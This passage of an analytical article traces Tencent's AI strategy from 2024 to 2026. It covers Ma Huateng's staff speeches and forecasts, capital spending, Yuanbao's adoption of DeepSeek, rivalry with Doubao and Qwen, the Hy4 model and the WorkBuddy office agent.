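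The other explanation is that he had different aims for different audiences. A chief executive may tell staff that they aren't yet in the lead to make them work harder, and may write about dignity and the elderly in a report that officials and charities will read. This accounts for more of the evidence, because greater frankness with staff would not explain why his warnings about AI appear in the published forewords and not in the reported speeches. He has also been candid with shareholders. In May 2026, according to an SCMP report that PulseAugur's *Tencent misses Q1 revenue targets, bets on new AI model for growth* relays, he told them that a year earlier Tencent had thought it was "on the boat" in AI, and then "found it was leaking". Neither staff speech, as reported, was as blunt about Tencent's position in AI.

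## What Tencent did afterwards

When Ma told staff in January 2025 that Tencent would keep investing in computing power, the company had already more than tripled its annual capital expenditure. This spending, which covers land and offices as well as servers and data centres, rose 221% in 2024 to 76.8 billion yuan. Almost half of the total came in the last three months of the year. In *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*, written for Jiemian, Lu attributes the late jump largely to chips for inference, which means running finished models for users.

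In March 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that capital spending would rise to the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Lu suggested that this could take it past 100 billion yuan. Tencent fell well short, spending 79.2 billion yuan, only 3% more than in 2024, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The table adds 2026 figures from Tencent's third-quarter results announcement for that year.

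| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76.8 | 11.6% |
| October to December 2024 | 36.6 | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 79.2 | 10.5% |
| October to December 2025 | 19.6 | 10.1% |
| January to September 2026 | 166.2 | 27.3% |
| July to September 2026 | 81.4 | 39.3% |

A hardware shortage probably explains much of the shortfall in 2025. Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026) mentions such constraints and says that Tencent was renting computing power and planned to raise capital expenditure in 2026. The figures in the table would mostly exclude rented capacity, so Tencent's computing power may have grown faster in 2025 than they show.

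Tencent's capital spending surged in 2026, and between July and September it exceeded the total for all of 2025. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that Tencent also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power that quarter. The company went from net cash of 107.1 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to net debt of 13.7 billion nine months later. Ma kept his promise of computing power, but more fully in 2026 than in the year he made it.

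His optimism about AI in advertising is harder to judge. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% in 2025, and the company cited AI-powered targeting as one reason it could charge more for ads. But advertising revenue had risen 20% in 2024, so growth did not speed up. By the third quarter of 2026, the gross margin on advertising had fallen to 52%, from 57% a year earlier. Tencent blamed this on the cost of running AI and on content for its short-drama service.

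### Yuanbao's transfer and the adoption of DeepSeek

When Yuanbao moved from TEG to the cloud division, CSIG, in January 2025, QQ Browser and the Sogou input method moved there too, according to Lu. CSIG, which mainly sold to companies, now ran several consumer products that were supposed to gain AI features.

The transfer alone is weak evidence about Hunyuan's quality, because companies often separate research from products whether or not the research is going well. But the transfer gave Yuanbao's managers their own goal of winning users, and less reason to insist on Tencent's own model.

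On 17 February 2025, five weeks after Ma's speech, Tencent announced that some Yuanbao users could put questions to either DeepSeek or Hunyuan's reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. WeChat was also testing DeepSeek, according to an AFP report in Fortune. Yuanbao's daily users rose more than twentyfold between February and March, and in early March it overtook DeepSeek's own app to become the most downloaded iPhone app in China, RTÉ reported.

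This is much stronger evidence against Hunyuan, because Yuanbao had run on Tencent's model for about nine months without attracting so many users. Tencent was also spending more on marketing Yuanbao at the time, so DeepSeek doesn't explain all of the growth. That same month, Tencent launched a new version of Hunyuan that it said answered faster than DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek had not become famous for its speed. Tencent had evidently concluded that Hunyuan was not yet good enough to be Yuanbao's only model.

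Tencent later changed the division of labour that Ma had set out in January 2025. In late 2025 it set up new departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, and gave them resources that had been scattered across the business groups, according to TMTPost. It also made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Ma told staff in January 2026 that Tencent would develop models and products together, with teams sharing design work and lending each other staff. If the other divisions just take the model they are given, a weak model holds all of them back. Ma came close to admitting this when he said that Tencent had realised during the year's changes that its main problem might lie in the infrastructure.

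### The forecast two years on

In January 2024 Ma forecast that no large AI-native application would appear within one or two years, a period that ended in January 2026. After the first year the outcome was still unclear. By March 2025 Yuanbao was China's third-largest AI-native app by daily users, but it had grown from a low base in a few weeks, and many of its new users may only have been curious.

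The research firm QuestMobile counted users of the main apps in the week of 8 to 14 December 2025, and TMTPost published the results. *大喊“生死存亡”，马化腾终于坐不住了* (2026), by 凤凰AI研究院, includes QuestMobile's monthly figures for September 2026.

| App | Owner | Weekly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 155 million | 419 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 82 million | 123 million |
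| Yuanbao | Tencent | 21 million | 37 million |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because many people open an app once a month but not every week. Neither column includes people who use Tencent's AI inside WeChat. Even so, if Ma meant that no mass-market AI app would appear at all, he was wrong before his two years were up.

Ma is not reported to have mentioned displacement in the 2024 speech, but he may have meant that no such app would displace the products people already used. If so, his forecast was more accurate. WeChat had 1.418 billion monthly users at the end of 2025, 2% more than a year earlier. QQ lost 3% of its users that year but had more than recovered by September 2026. Search engines were more vulnerable, and Baidu said as early as February 2025 that it would build DeepSeek into its own.

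Tencent acted as if it only partly believed the forecast. It released Yuanbao about four months after the speech but did not push it hard for most of that first year. By the time it tried, Doubao was far ahead.

### January 2026: steady but slow

AI was the main subject of Ma's speech on 26 January 2026, after being a minor one in 2024 and 2025. Ma began by reassuring staff that every company has its own genes and constitution and that Tencent's style was "steady and sure", 吴 reported. But he also said Tencent had been slow to act and its AI infrastructure was weak.

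At a meeting in January 2026, Ma called AI the only Tencent business then worth heavy investment. TMTPost gives the remark without a date at the start of its article but dates it to January 2026 further down, so it is not from the January 2025 speech.

Ma could call Tencent both steady and slow because he was describing different parts of its AI work. He conceded that it had been late in models and infrastructure, and said that since Yao's arrival it had rebuilt the Hunyuan team and hired more people who had specialised in AI from the start. According to Zheng, he defended WeChat's approach, saying its use of AI "appears relatively slow" because Tencent did not want one central entry point for AI and preferred to let users decide when and where to turn it on.

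He also criticized a phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could operate other apps for the user. WeChat had already restricted the assistant. He said that recording people's screens and uploading them to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". Press accounts of the two earlier speeches include no similar remarks about the safety of an AI product. His complaint was about privacy, but it also suited Tencent's interests, because an outside assistant that operates WeChat could come between Tencent and its users.

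In February 2026 Tencent tried to catch up by giving away a billion yuan through Yuanbao. Ma hoped to repeat the success of 2015, when the company gave away 500 million yuan through WeChat during the televised Spring Festival gala and brought huge numbers of people to its payment service. Yuanbao reached 50 million users on 16 February, the day Doubao passed 100 million, and both then lost users. If the counts are comparable, fewer people used Yuanbao in all of September than on 16 February.

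The comparison with 2015 was probably too hopeful. People needed their friends to join before they could send each other red packets, but a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it. Ma seems to have seen the problem, since at the same meeting he announced Yuanbao Pai, a feature that lets groups of friends chat, watch films and listen to music together with the AI.

In May Ma told shareholders that Tencent was now on the boat but not yet firmly seated, and that he hoped the boat would go faster.

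### November 2026: survival

By Tencent's 28th anniversary on 11 November 2026, its executives were no longer reassuring about AI. In notes published five days later, they called AI a matter of survival and wrote that a company that does not embrace it will be overthrown. They also warned that anyone who doesn't invest now may not be able to take part later, though they promised to monitor the returns. Half of the staff in the core businesses were to defend those businesses, while the other half took on new work.

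The notes name Ma and Lau only jointly, as calling it an honour to take part in such a change. However, 21世纪经济报道 (21st Century Business Herald) attributes to Ma the passage about waves swallowing the hills while people sit and admire the view. The Securities Times quotes him as calling the change a matter of life and death and saying that Tencent had never before run a business that needed so many physical assets. It also quotes him as saying that, frankly, it was already a bit late. The matching passage in the published notes includes the waves and the ships but not that admission. Either someone at Tencent cut it or the newspaper's source had remembered a private aside. Ma had made similar admissions in January and May, so the quotation is believable.

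The notes present their three principles for AI, including human control, as the reason for investing so heavily, and argue that making AI safe requires many different AIs. This argument has some merit, since a variety of systems makes it harder for one company or one faulty model to dominate. But somebody also has to control each additional system, and the principle of human control does not explain how Tencent would do that or what it would do if control meant slowing down.

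### Did Tencent wait too long?

TMTPost argues it did. For twenty years Tencent let others test a market, then overtook them with a better product and its huge user base. TMTPost thinks this approach fails in AI because a company must build the computing power, data and research teams years before it knows which products will need them. It also thinks an early lead grows. If so, Ma's light-bulb argument of 2023 fails.

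A commentary by 金错刀, *“生死存亡”的腾讯，让马化腾笑不出来了* (2026), makes a similar case from Tencent's history. Hunyuan arrived about half a year after Baidu's model, and Tencent modestly called it half-finished. Ma's assessments also became more negative, from "not too far behind" in 2024 to a comparison with a leaking boat in 2026.

Tencent's share price is less useful as evidence, because investors may have been objecting to the company's haste in 2026 as much as to its earlier patience. The shares closed at HK$393.8 on 21 October 2026, almost 40% below their high near the start of the year. 凤凰AI研究院 reports that analysts were worried about profits, which the new spending was reducing.

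Yao replied to the critics at a Tencent cloud conference in June 2026. He called AI "a long-term game" whose second half was just starting, according to *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026). He compared the field to personal computers in the 1970s and did not expect ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to remain the only hugely successful AI apps. He considered setbacks normal at this stage and said what mattered was being honest about shortcomings and patient in correcting them.

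Yao runs Tencent's model development, so he was defending his own prospects. His reply is also about whether Tencent can still win, which it could do even if it had lost a great deal by waiting. The growth of Alibaba's Qwen app does give his reply some support, though, because it suggests that an early lead is not decisive. In December 2025 Qwen had recently launched and had not yet caught up with Yuanbao. By September 2026 it had 158 million monthly users, more than DeepSeek and over four times as many as Yuanbao.

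Qwen's rise suggests that Yuanbao's late start was not its only problem, because Alibaba started its push later and did much better.

### Hy4 and the products in late 2026

Tencent's rebuilt team released Hunyuan 3.0 in April 2026 and a preview of its successor, Hy4, on 28 August. The preview had 770 billion parameters and used 49 billion of them at a time, according to *Tencent Releases and Open-Sources Tencent Hy4 preview* (Tencent, 2026). This total is lower than the roughly one trillion parameters Tencent had announced for Hunyuan in early 2024. *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) noted that the preview could be slow on difficult questions and sometimes checked its own work too much.

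The full model followed on 4 November. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that it can interpret images and operate a computer, and that Tencent released its weights on 20 November so that developers can run it themselves. Tencent ranks it among the world's leading open-source models, a group that excludes closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

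In a blind test, 213 finance professionals judged models on 579 tasks from their field. Hy4 scored 3.04, just ahead of a DeepSeek model on 2.97, while two other Chinese models scored 2.68, according to Tencent's press release. Tencent ran the test with its finance arm, after training Hy4 specifically for financial work. The DeepSeek model was also a "Flash" version, a label companies usually give to faster and cheaper models. Hy4 also ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena on 6 November, according to Tencent's results announcement.

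Tencent's board had already called Hunyuan "top-tier" in March 2024, so the company's praise for its own models deserves some skepticism. Its claims about Hy4 are more credible because anyone with enough hardware can now download the model and test it.

Tencent has also used Hy4 to improve the systems that train smaller models. It calls this a step in "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI.

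Tencent's most successful AI product is WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, rather than Yuanbao. By early November 2026, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, who together used over 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent believes this makes it the largest AI application in China. It has far fewer users than Doubao, but an agent working through a long task uses many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Lau told investors that WorkBuddy's sales were running at more than $500 million a year, according to *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026).

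The November notes describe WorkBuddy as Tencent's first AI-native product to gain traction, as TechNode's *Tencent publishes all-hands notes urging teams to rebuild their businesses around AI* (2026) also reports. WorkBuddy was then about eight months old, so its success came after the two years in Ma's forecast had ended, and the forecast was right about Tencent even though it was wrong about China.

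In January 2025, WeChat was among the products due to receive agents. Its assistant, Xiaowei, had 30 million daily users by November 2026, although Tencent was still testing it with only some of WeChat's users.

Hy4, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and Tencent's other new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter by about 15 billion yuan. The profit fell by 6%, but would have grown by 8% without them. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors that he expects capital expenditure to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau told them that restrictions on advanced chips would affect training and might therefore delay Tencent's next model.
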